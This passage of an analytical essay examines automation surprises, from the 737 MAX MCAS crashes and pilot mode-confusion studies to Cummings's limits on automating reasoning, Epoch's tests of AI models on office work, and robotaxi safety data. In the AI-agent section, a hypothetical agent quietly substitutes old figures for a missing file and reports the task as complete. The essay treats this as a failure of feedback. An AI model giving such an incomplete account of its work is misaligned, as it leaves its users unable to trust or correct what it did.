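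MCAS became active when the crew raised the flaps, the wing panels that give extra lift at low speed. The captain countered it with a thumb switch that moves the stabilizer back. He then had the flaps partly lowered, which stopped MCAS, but the crew raised them again. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed down. After 21 activations of MCAS, the captain handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been using the switch. The first officer used it too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

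The captain kept the aircraft flying for several minutes without knowing what he was correcting for. Operators can sometimes correct a system they do not understand, but they struggle to explain to someone else what they are doing.

Surprise explains less of the Ethiopian crash. By then Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, and according to Barshi and colleagues the crew supposedly knew about it and how to disable it. Dekker and Woods describe how the crew turned off the electric motor but could not move the stabilizer with the hand wheel because the aircraft was going too fast. They could only turn the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Better feedback would have done little to help, because the crew had no means of overcoming the system.

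A malfunction started both accidents, and brittle software made its effects much worse. If Boeing had designed MCAS to compare two sensors and shut off when they disagreed, neither crew would have had to counteract it.

### Feedback, training or too much automation

Woods and Sarter found that after an accident involving automation, people tend to blame either the pilots or the amount of automation. They rejected both explanations and described automation surprises as failures of coordination between people and machines. This description is fair, but it does not identify what an airline or a manufacturer should change.

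The case for better feedback is strong, because pilots stared at a display without noticing that the landing beam had gone, and two very different descents looked nearly identical. Poor feedback also keeps pilots from learning, because they cannot connect a mode change they never saw with what the aircraft does next. But Sarter and Woods did not test the same tasks with an improved display, so their studies do not show how many errors better feedback would have prevented.

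Experience also matters. After entering new targets, five of the six pilots in training forgot at least once to switch on the mode that would use them, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.007, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Sarter and Woods found major differences between the groups on only three tasks, and the aborted takeoff was not one of them. Pilots seldom abort a takeoff at 40 knots, so they learn little about it from years of ordinary flying. Simulator training could fill such gaps, but training managers told Woods and Sarter that learning the systems took more time than the airlines had.

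Removing automation would prevent some surprises but give up important safety benefits. In an article attached to Cummings's Senate testimony, *Hands Off* (2016), she and Ryan note that the accident rate of commercial jets fell from about 4 per million departures to 1.4 after automation began to spread in the mid-1970s. They credit automation with a key role, although other improvements in the same period make its share hard to isolate.

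Pilots can also use less automation when it is hardest to manage. When pilots in the simulator had to join a new course at low altitude, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots chose a simple mode they could set quickly. Five of the six pilots in training programmed the flight computer, which took longer and kept their eyes off the instruments. At 29,000 feet, where they had more time, most of the experienced pilots programmed the computer too.

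The right remedy for an automation surprise depends on its cause. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, distinguishes operators who misunderstand the automation from those who lack information about its current state, and argues that no single approach can help both. A clearer mode label will not help a pilot who has never learned that the autothrottle pushes the levers forward again below 64 knots, and if a pilot knows the difference between a descent angle and a vertical speed but misreads a display that makes them look alike, more training will do little. For MCAS, the most urgent change was to limit what the software could do based on one sensor.

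### AI agents without fixed modes

A language-model agent has no complete list of modes for its user to learn. Some coding agents have settings that resemble modes, such as one that only proposes changes and another that makes them. But the effect of an instruction also depends on the earlier conversation, the files the agent has read, the tools it can use and instructions from the company that runs it. "Clean up this folder" may lead to a list of suggestions in one session and deleted files in another.

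The conditions that Woods and Sarter identified therefore apply to agents, in some ways more strongly than to autopilots. An agent may work for hours without a new instruction. It has no written table of rules from which its user could learn its behavior. Feedback is often a short summary that the agent itself writes at the end. A user who doubts that summary has no equivalent of a pilot's altimeter to check and has to inspect the work.

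Such a summary can leave out something that blocked the agent's work, such as a missing file, so an agent can stay within its instructions and still leave its user badly informed.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to update a sales report for four regions, but the file for one region is missing. The agent fills the gap with last quarter's figures and reports that the update is complete. The manager finds out two weeks later, when a colleague questions the total. If the agent had mentioned the missing file, the manager could have sent it within minutes. Using the old figures might even have been a sensible stopgap, but the agent caused harm by not telling the manager it had done so.

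When an agent detects an obstacle but does not mention it unprompted, the problem is feedback, and a standing instruction to report obstacles may help. Such an instruction cannot help with obstacles the agent has not detected. The silent tool faults in ToolMaze, for example, gave the agent no error message to pass on.

A user can ask an agent in plain language what it is doing and why, which pilots could not do with older automation such as the flight management system. But the answer may be incomplete or wrong, so it cannot replace an independent record. Software outside the model can log every file the agent failed to open and every command that returned an error, then show these to the user next to the agent's summary. The log would need to be selective, because a user could easily overlook a missing file in a list of 3,000 routine events.

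Woods warned in 2025 that more capable software agents will do more harm when they misbehave, because people give them more authority. Researchers could study how often these agents surprise their users, much as Sarter and Woods studied pilots. They could stop people partway through a task, ask what they think the agent has done and will do next, and compare the answers with the agent's log. Relying on users' reports alone would miss misunderstandings that users have not yet discovered.

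## Cummings's account of which kinds of reasoning can be automated

The airline pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator managed routine tasks easily but struggled with unusual ones. Cummings thinks computers have the same weakness to a greater degree. In 2014 she proposed a way to predict where it would appear, by sorting tasks according to the kind of reasoning they require and how much uncertainty they involve.

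### Skill, rules, knowledge and expertise

Her scheme extends one that the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behavior, and Cummings explained them with examples from flying.

Skill-based behavior is practiced, automatic movement that corrects the difference between how things are and how they should be. Pilots use it to hold an aircraft on its heading, altitude and airspeed, and student pilots spend most of their training learning it. Autopilots do it better, partly because people find it very hard to concentrate on such a task for more than 20 or 30 minutes.

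Rule-based behavior means following a stored procedure. When an engine warning light comes on, pilots find the right checklist in a manual and follow it. Choosing the checklist is often the hard part, because several things may have failed at once and one alarm sound can have more than one cause. Cummings placed optimization algorithms at this level, so her much-cited remark about brittleness concerns software that follows rules.

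Knowledge-based behavior is needed when no procedure determines what to do and someone has to work out a plan from an understanding of the situation. When US Airways flight 1549 lost engine power in 2009, the captain had to choose between landing at a nearby airport and landing in the Hudson River. He quickly imagined how each attempt would go and chose the river. Meanwhile, the Airbus's computers trimmed the aircraft, calculated the best gliding speed and adjusted the pitch for landing, which pilots find difficult to do by hand.

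Cummings added expertise as a fourth kind of reasoning. People gain it by using their knowledge under very different conditions, until they can quickly assess an uncertain situation without comparing every option. In her view, a pilot with thousands of uneventful hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same number of hours. She blamed a lack of knowledge and expertise for the crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots could not cope when ice caused false instrument readings.

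The four kinds shade into one another, and uncertainty rises from the first to the last. Her advice on automation follows the same order:

| Kind of behavior | How far to automate it |
|---|---|
| Skill | The best candidate, if sensors reliably report the situation and any errors |
| Rule | A possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge | Some automation can help to organize, filter and combine data |
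| Expertise | People reason better, but automation can help as a teammate |

Whether a skilled task can be automated depends heavily on sensors. Robotic surgery is largely skilled movement, but in 2014 a surgeon still guided every instrument remotely because the tools lacked sensors good enough to correct their own errors. Driving is also mostly skill, yet a driverless car had great trouble reading a traffic officer's gestures. Self-driving trucks at mines, which only shuttle between fixed points, repeated the same path so well that they wore ruts in the road, and programmers had to add some variation.

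### The argument of 2021

Seven years later, Cummings applied the scheme to machine learning. Her case against trusting it alone with people's lives runs roughly as follows:

1. Acting safely under uncertainty requires top-down reasoning, which uses expectation and context to fill gaps in what the senses report.
2. Machine learning works bottom-up, by building patterns out of data.
3. More data does not supply the missing reasoning.
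4. Combining machine learning with hand-written symbolic rules does not supply it either.
5. Machine-learning systems should therefore not run safety-critical systems, where a failure can kill, without significant human oversight.

People use both kinds of reasoning together. If snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver sees the rest and infers where the covered part runs. A vision program trained to recognize whole lines may not detect the marking.

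Cummings's main example is a stop sign partly hidden by leaves. Stopping at a clearly visible sign is rule-based behavior, and a computer can do it. When leaves cover half the sign, the driver has to infer what it is from a bit of red, part of an edge and the fact that such signs stand at junctions before applying the rule about stopping. A car that mistakes the red patch for part of the bush will drive on, however well its engineers programmed it to stop. Cummings regards this inference as knowledge-based and reserves expertise for harder cases, such as a junction with several contradictory signs.

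Some invented numbers show what context adds. Suppose that 60% of junctions like this one have a stop sign, and that a camera picks up a red patch at 90% of half-hidden signs but also at 5% of places without one. By Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating probabilities, the chance that the patch is a stop sign is

(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4) ≈ 96%

On a highway where only one place in 1,000 has a stop sign, the same red patch has about a 2% chance of being one. The chance differs only because the driver expects fewer stop signs there.

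A computer can do this sum. The hard parts are getting the right expectations for every kind of place and noticing when they no longer hold, for example because a road crew put up a temporary sign that morning.

### Do learning systems lack top-down reasoning?

The claim that safety requires filling gaps is mostly right, though a machine can sometimes be safe without doing so. A car that brakes for any solid object in its path doesn't have to know that the object is a motorcycle lying on its side. But such caution has limits. In 2017 a truck in Las Vegas backed slowly toward a driverless shuttle, and the truck's driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for this, and the truck hit it. Cummings treats the crash as a failure to understand another driver's intentions. She also mentions that the shuttle could not drive in reverse, so better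 reasoning alone would not have moved it out of the way.

Her description of machine learning as bottom-up has held up much less well. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict part of its input from the rest, such as the next word of a sentence or a missing piece of a picture. One direct use is filling in the hidden parts of an image, which is very close to what the driver does when leaves obscure the stop sign. The network learned its expectations from data, but it still uses them to fill gaps, and drivers also learned from experience where to expect stop signs. Cummings's argument conflates how a system learns with what it can do afterwards.

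A network that fills in a missing patch may guess plausibly but wrongly, producing a convincing sign where there is only a red balloon. People make this mistake too. Cummings illustrates top-down reasoning with the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of notched circles and V shapes in which most people see a bright triangle that nobody drew. She counts this as a human strength, although the triangle is an illusion. A wrong expectation probably also contributed to the Bangalore crash. Expectations help when they are right, but a safe system also needs some way to tell when to doubt them.

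The evidence for Cummings's argument about data is mixed. She was criticizing engineers who gathered data for one problem at a time. Models trained on very broad data have since gained a lot of general knowledge that nobody collected with a particular problem in mind. But gaps in the data still matter, as they did for the small agents that Yang and colleagues trained.

Cummings's rejection of symbolic rules was too broad. She argued that learning covers the bottom of her scale and rules cover the next step, so combining them would still not automate the top. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean combined a learning system with a strict symbolic checker, and neither could have done the work alone. But her objection to rules still partly holds, at least for perception, because no such checker can determine whether a patch of red in front of a car is a sign.

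### What mathematics does to the scheme

In 2014 Cummings wrote that knowledge-based reasoning and especially expertise were, for now, "outside the realm of computers". She expected this to change only slowly.

AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, describes one result, a 1,147-page proof by an OpenAI model that also has a computer-checked version. The proof settles part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for equations physicists use to describe forces between particles.

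Such a proof seems to count as knowledge-based reasoning. An open problem has no checklist to follow, so whoever solves it has to form a plan from an understanding of the subject and revise that plan when it fails, which is close to Rasmussen's definition.

Cummings could explain the new proofs as she explained earlier successes, but those explanations don't fit them very well. She thought that IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, only searched large databases and matched patterns, and that people mistook this for knowledge. The answer to an open problem, however, isn't in any database. She called chess a setting of low uncertainty because a computer can search its large but finite set of outcomes, but there is no finite list of possible proofs to search.

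Her point about low uncertainty does apply, though. She defines uncertainty as what arises when nobody can determine a situation precisely, often because information is missing or degraded. A mathematician has no such trouble with the axioms. Cummings drew difficulty and uncertainty as rising together, but they can come apart:

| | The facts are clear | The facts are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Easy reasoning | Holding altitude with good instruments | Recognizing a half-hidden stop sign |
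| Hard reasoning | Proving an open theorem | Choosing where to land without engines |

Computers took over the tasks in the top left decades ago and have now made great progress on those in the bottom left. So the prediction that machines would fail at knowledge-based reasoning was wrong, but they may still struggle with uncertainty, as predicted.

### Is uncertainty about the world a separate problem?

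Thinking for longer helps with a theorem because everything the proof needs is available from the start. A pilot can't work out by thinking alone whether the gap between two thunderstorms is about to close, and can't retry a landing the way a model retries a proof.

But the separation isn't complete, because good reasoning helps to decide which facts to look for, which plan leaves room for error and how much to trust a strange reading. People lack the missing facts too, so Cummings's conclusion also depends on the claim that people are better than machines at acting without them. The captain's performance on flight 1549 supports that claim, but the crew's performance on Air France 447 does not.

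Games offer a partial test, because a game can involve a lot of chance and still have fixed rules. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards and draws from it at random. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had the highest win rate of any model at the hardest difficulty, 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The models had less information about a sequel released in 2026. At its hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its runs, and top players win about 95%.

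The models were struggling here with something other than the physical world. It may be chance, the long chain of decisions or simply clicking the right things on a screen, and the scores can't be used to distinguish between these causes. The scores also changed quickly, since leading models could barely beat the game six months earlier.

A second game bears on Cummings's idea that expertise comes from varied experience. Epoch AI built a benchmark around a complex board game to test whether models get better at a hard task by attempting it. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) summarizes early results, which suggest that models struggle to improve this way. If this holds for newer models, a system could have more written knowledge than any pilot and still learn little from its own near-misses.

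### Judgement in open-ended work

Office work is also uncertain because nobody has written down exactly what a good result would be, even when the facts are available. Epoch's tests of models on its own work are the most useful evidence on this, because the group held the models to the standard it sets for employees.

In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Mantell and Stewart write that each model had about as much background as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. Each model got one attempt per task, with no human help. The score was the share of items on a marking list that the work met.

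Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% on this test is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those pieces. The models did best on clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, but did worse when they had to pick up a style from examples or decide what mattered. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many samples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart too crowded to convey its point.

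One error looks very much like the weakness Cummings described. In an experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too few tokens for 22% of the runs to return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher who saw so many empty results would suspect a mistake in the set-up and check that first. GPT-6 Astra had all the information it needed but did not suspect a mistake.

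Hong graded the work in the November round by hand, and no model met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

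If a piece of work has to satisfy every item on a list, a model can have a high average score and still never pass. On a hypothetical list of ten items, a model that meets each one independently 65% of the time would pass the whole list about 1% of the time. At 82% per item it would pass about 14% of the time, and at 98% about 82%. On these assumptions, most of the gain in finished work comes when the per-item rate is already high, so a task can look far from automation until shortly before it is automated. Epoch has already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

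Epoch's study is small, and the group set its own standard. A new employee would also normally get comments on a first draft, while the models got none. But larger or quite different tests agree with the general picture:

- The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent managed 2.5% when the test first came out.
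- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents tried to invent a new training technique. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement that a recent human invention had brought.

Both results fit Cummings's ranking, in which work gets harder to automate as it calls for more judgement. But a sixfold rise on the same kind of projects is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier to automation. Because all of this work happens on a computer, bad sensors and bad weather can't be the only reasons automated systems struggle with judgement.

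### Readiness levels

Cummings's 2021 article also has a more practical side, which depends less on what machines can do in principle. She asked how a buyer or regulator could tell whether a system is ready, and turned to the technology readiness levels that NASA introduced in the 1970s. There are now nine. The first four run from basic principles to tests of parts in a laboratory, and the rest concern the step into the world:

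| Level | What engineers have shown |
|---|---|
| 5 | The parts work in a relevant environment |
| 6 | A prototype of the system works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype works in the environment where people will use it |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests |
| 9 | The system has worked in real missions |

Level 6 calls for a demonstration in a relevant environment, which shares some important features with the real one. Level 7 calls for a realistic environment, which has everything the system will meet in service. Cummings put the driverless cars of the time at level 6. They gave impressive demonstrations in Arizona and California but could not yet work reliably in rain or snow, in low sun, or on roads with faded lines. A level 6 demonstration, like a test of the invented System A inside its envelope, leaves out the conditions in which performance might collapse.

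She adopted a threshold from the US Government Accountability Office, which considers the risk of going ahead acceptably low once a technology has worked "in its final form, fit, and function within a realistic environment". The final form matters as much as the environment. If a carmaker replaces a laser sensor, engineers have to recalibrate and retrain the software that relies on it, so the system on the road is no longer the one they tested. This is easy to miss because the levels are defined without reference to software. Cummings thought the Boeing 737 MAX had this problem. The aircraft had a long record at level 9, but its new control software was probably at level 5 or 6, which lowered the readiness of the whole aircraft to that level.

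Her warning about cost is less careful. The Accountability Office found that in military programs that had treated level 6 technology as level 7, 60% of the cost growth came after production started. Cummings then asks whether the driverless-car industry could survive cost growth of 60% or more, which is a different figure. If a $100 million program goes $10 million over budget, and $6 million of that comes after production starts, then 60% of the cost growth came after production started, but total costs grew by only 10%.

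For current AI, the levels are a better guide than the claim about top-down reasoning, because they rely on evidence from use and assume nothing about how the system works inside. They need some adapting, though. A car can be at level 7 on dry streets in Phoenix and level 6 in Boston in January, so a level means little unless the operating conditions are stated. The final form of a language model is also hard to identify. By the time Epoch published its November results, the two leading models from October already had successors. New Lines Institute (2026), a US policy group, has proposed that the government determine whether autonomous systems need their own readiness levels.

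### Whether Cummings has changed her mind

Cummings has not softened her position in her public statements from 2025 and 2026, and she has become stricter about generative AI, which includes language models. In 2021 she would accept machine learning in safety-critical systems with significant human oversight, and she saw a place for imperfect systems such as slow shuttles on protected routes. In *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, the slides for a 2025 keynote, she gives this rule for generative AI: "Never in safety-critical systems". She doesn't reject the technology for other work. On INSA's *From Action Plan to Mission Impact* (2026), a podcast for people in US intelligence and national security, she discussed how to tell when AI is the right tool and the danger of relying on language models too much.

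Her reason has also changed. In September 2026 she told Duncombe that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and that this variation makes it both creative and prone to unpredictable errors. She called putting such models in charge of weapons the worst idea ever, and opposed using them inside nuclear reactors just as firmly.

Variation makes a system harder to certify, because one successful test is weaker evidence that the next run will succeed. But variation is a weaker reason to ban a system than its lack of reasoning. Engineers can make a language model much more repeatable by having it always choose the most likely next word, but it may then repeat the same mistake. MCAS behaved consistently and still kept wrongly pushing the plane's nose down.

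Cummings also said at a conference, according to the military communications and electronics association AFCEA, that companies must not put generative AI into any safety-critical system, especially if no part of the government can evaluate it. Better public testing could address the concern about evaluation, but a complete ban would still exclude language models at any level of readiness, even for a narrow job under close supervision.

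## Driverless cars as a test of the argument

Driverless cars were Cummings's main example in 2021, and they have since driven far enough to test what she wrote about them. Driving combines both difficulties in the brittleness claim. Conditions change during a trip as lights turn red, rain starts and crews close lanes, and the right move for one car depends on what the others do. A driver turning left has to judge whether the oncoming car will slow down, while the oncoming driver is judging whether the first car will wait.

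A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, has to manage this with nobody at the wheel to take over. Since 2021, US companies have had to report their driverless cars' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that Cummings advised. As a result, the cars' mistakes are publicly documented in more detail than those of most automated systems.

### Cummings's study of California crashes

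Cummings studied more than 200 crashes in California between December 2021 and November 2023, using many of the reports to NHTSA. The cars belonged to Waymo, a sister company of Google; Cruise, which General Motors has since closed; and Zoox. The study apparently became Cummings and Bauchwitz's *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, a paper in an engineering journal. A truckers' magazine published the main figures in Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025):

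| Drivers | Crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| Average human driver, outside interstates | 224 |
| Waymo | About 1,000 |
| Ride-hailing drivers (such as Uber and Lyft) | Nearly 1,400 |
| Cruise | Up to 3,000 |
| Zoox | Up to 4,000 |

Cummings told Land Line that Waymo was at best on par with ride-hailing drivers, whom she considered four to six times as dangerous as the average driver. But she put little weight on the rates, because the three companies had driven only millions of miles, while human drivers cover more than 3 trillion a year. She was more interested in why the cars crashed. The slides for her 2025 keynote sort the failures under four headings:

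- **Perception.** In about 10% of the crashes, the car failed to detect an object. In about half, it detected something that wasn't there.
- **Struck from behind.** In nearly half of the crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of the driverless car. This was about twice the proportion among human drivers.
- **Unexpected actions by others.** Nearly a third of the crashes began this way, for example when someone ran a red light or opened a car door into traffic.
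- **Planning.** Cummings gives no figure for this on the slides, and it is hard to separate from the previous heading. Some cars detected a vehicle backing out of a driveway but neither slowed down nor honked. The other driver did something unexpected, but the driverless car also planned badly.

### What counts as a crash

The rates in the table probably aren't comparable. At the time, companies had to report any physical contact with a driverless car, including scrapes that most drivers would ignore. Statistics on human drivers usually come from police reports, and more than half of US crashes are never reported to the police.

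Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to apply one standard to both. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They tried to disregard the costly sensors and the company name on the car. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the crashes.

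Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies don't publish their mileage, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver. Teoh and colleagues compared them with human drivers in the same urban areas and left out freeways, which the driverless cars did not yet use.

| What counts as a Waymo crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
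|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash Waymo reported | 7.4 | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| Crashes a reasonable person would or might report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with a known injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

The first row divides Waymo's 372 reported driverless crashes by its mileage, while the human figures all cover police-reported crashes. The same cars on the same roads therefore look much worse or much better than human drivers depending on which crashes are counted. If human drivers leave half of their crashes unreported, their true rate is about 8.1, and Waymo no longer looks worse even in the first row.

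The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. The rate of 4.06 per million miles is 406 per 100 million, almost twice the figure that Cummings used for the average driver. Drivers have more chances to hit something on city streets than on country roads, so comparing an urban robotaxi with a nationwide average makes it look worse.

Results also varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though Waymo had only two reportable crashes there. Waymo drove most of its miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, while Los Angeles accounts for a large share of the human driving. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the overall result only slightly, from 68% lower to about 67% lower.

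These results provide little evidence about other companies. An earlier comparison, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed considerably more often per mile than human drivers, while test cars with a safety driver did about as well as Uber drivers in San Francisco.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo has since driven much farther, and reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, or 841 fewer. This implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or 55 fewer, which implies about three instead of 58. That count could easily have been one or eight by chance, but even eight would be 86% fewer.

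Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, but its researchers publish in journals. In Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who studies road safety, says Waymo has been the best of the companies at this kind of analysis. Teoh and colleagues did their own count of crashes, and their result was in the same direction as Waymo's.

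Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the size of this effect using crashes above a set level of severity. Someone was injured in 66% of human drivers' crashes and 28% of driverless cars' crashes, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. If the same ratio held for Waymo's latest figures, having a passenger in every car would shrink the 82% reduction to about 72%. Fewer injuries are still a benefit, unless empty cars add so much traffic that they cause other crashes.

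Slower streets may account for some of the rest. About 48% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues did not have mileage broken down by speed limit, so they could not tell how much this mattered.

The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for predicting what happens if robotaxis replace typical drivers, but a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. In Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by a system that no longer exists in the same form.

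Even allowing for these objections, Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on ordinary city streets.

### Phantom braking and other drivers

Cummings suspected that driverless cars caused many of the crashes in which someone hit them from behind. The cars sometimes brake hard for no apparent reason, which engineers call phantom braking. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she wrote that the cause was still unknown and that nobody had anticipated the problem. NHTSA was investigating Zoox for phantom braking when her study came out.

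A high proportion of these crashes is weak evidence of phantom braking, though. If a car seldom hits anything, most of its crashes will be ones in which something hits it. In Teoh and colleagues' data, another driver ran into the back of the car in 20% of Waymo's reportable crashes and 11% of human drivers', nearly the same doubling that Cummings found. Per mile, however, Waymo had 40% fewer such crashes than human drivers. That estimate rests on only 13 crashes, and the plausible range runs from 65% fewer to 3% more, but it does not suggest that Waymo's braking made such crashes more common.

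Phantom braking may still have caused some of these rear-end crashes. Among reportable rear-end crashes at all the companies, Teoh and colleagues judged that the driverless car was or might have been the main contributor in 13%, although it hit the other vehicle in only about 6%. So in a few cases the driverless car was probably partly to blame for being hit. Jang found no signs of abrupt braking, but the test was whether the car was stationary at impact, and a car that brakes suddenly may still be moving when another vehicle hits it.

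All of this research relies partly on descriptions that the companies wrote. Jang used a language model to classify, from these descriptions, which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only seven. Sorting crashes by cause from these descriptions may therefore miss some of the driverless cars' mistakes.

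Cummings's other concern was that the cars don't understand people. She told Land Line that the cars always predict average behavior, while drivers often do something else. If this were a serious weakness, it should show up at intersections, where each driver has to anticipate the others. But *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a study of 56.7 million miles by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, found that the cars did especially well there. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, as well as 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Teoh and colleagues counted only three crashes with cyclists, too few to check the last figure. Those three put Waymo's rate 19% above the human one, with a very wide margin of error.

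The cars may manage this without understanding anyone's intentions. A car that monitors every direction at once, reacts quickly and leaves plenty of room can avoid a driver who runs a red light even if it didn't predict that the driver would. That seems to be enough to prevent crashes most of the time.

### Failures in unusual conditions

This kind of caution sometimes goes wrong. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), the car then drove 20 feet to the curb with the woman pinned beneath it. Pulling over is sensible after most crashes, but here it added to her injuries, and a person would probably have stopped at once.

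Waymo's freeway problems were less gruesome but recurred. The company began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides nationwide after cars drove into construction zones. It made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

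On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department as calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones with workers and equipment. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides in other states too.

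The safety figures don't contradict the ban, because they hardly cover the situations it addresses. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways. Crash counts also leave out cars that drive past a road crew without hitting anyone. Streetsblog SF (2026) similarly criticized Teoh and colleagues' study for leaving out robotaxis that passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles.

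Construction zones look like a case of brittleness, but the public record can't confirm it, because measuring the drop in performance would require knowing how many closures Waymo's cars handled correctly. The cars' errors were clearly not independent, though. After one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place. Three of Waymo's cars did so on one day.

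### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the resulting gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark lights. But Waymo's cars added to it by stopping in the road, some of them in intersections.

The cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The trouble came from remote assistance. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), a car in an uncertain situation sends a question to one of Waymo's "fleet response" agents, who reviews it and answers. The agent does not drive the car remotely, but the car may wait for the answer before it moves.

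During the power cut, cars occasionally sent requests for an agent to confirm that it was safe to cross. So many requests came at once that they piled up, and according to InsideEVs, cars froze while waiting for replies. Waymo eventually had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

A help desk that normally has plenty of spare time can still fail this badly. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and five agents, who each need one minute per request, so together they can answer 300 requests an hour. On a normal day each car needs help once every ten hours. That makes 100 requests an hour, so the agents are idle two-thirds of the time.

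Now the power fails, and each moving car needs help twice an hour. The agents can still answer only 300 requests an hour, which is enough to keep 150 cars moving. The rest of the fleet gradually joins the queue, until about 850 cars are standing still. To prevent this, the company would need 34 agents instead of five, and nearly all of them would have nothing to do on a normal day.

A few agents can support many cars only if the cars need help at different times. A city-wide disturbance gives all the cars the same reason to request help, which leads to the saturation Woods describes. It can also damage the help system. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage knocked out cellular networks along with the traffic lights, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen in the streets.

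The stalled cars then got in one another's way. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law center, agents may have to move one robotaxi before they can free another. This is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case. A request that would have delayed one passenger by a minute on a normal night could therefore hold up a whole street.

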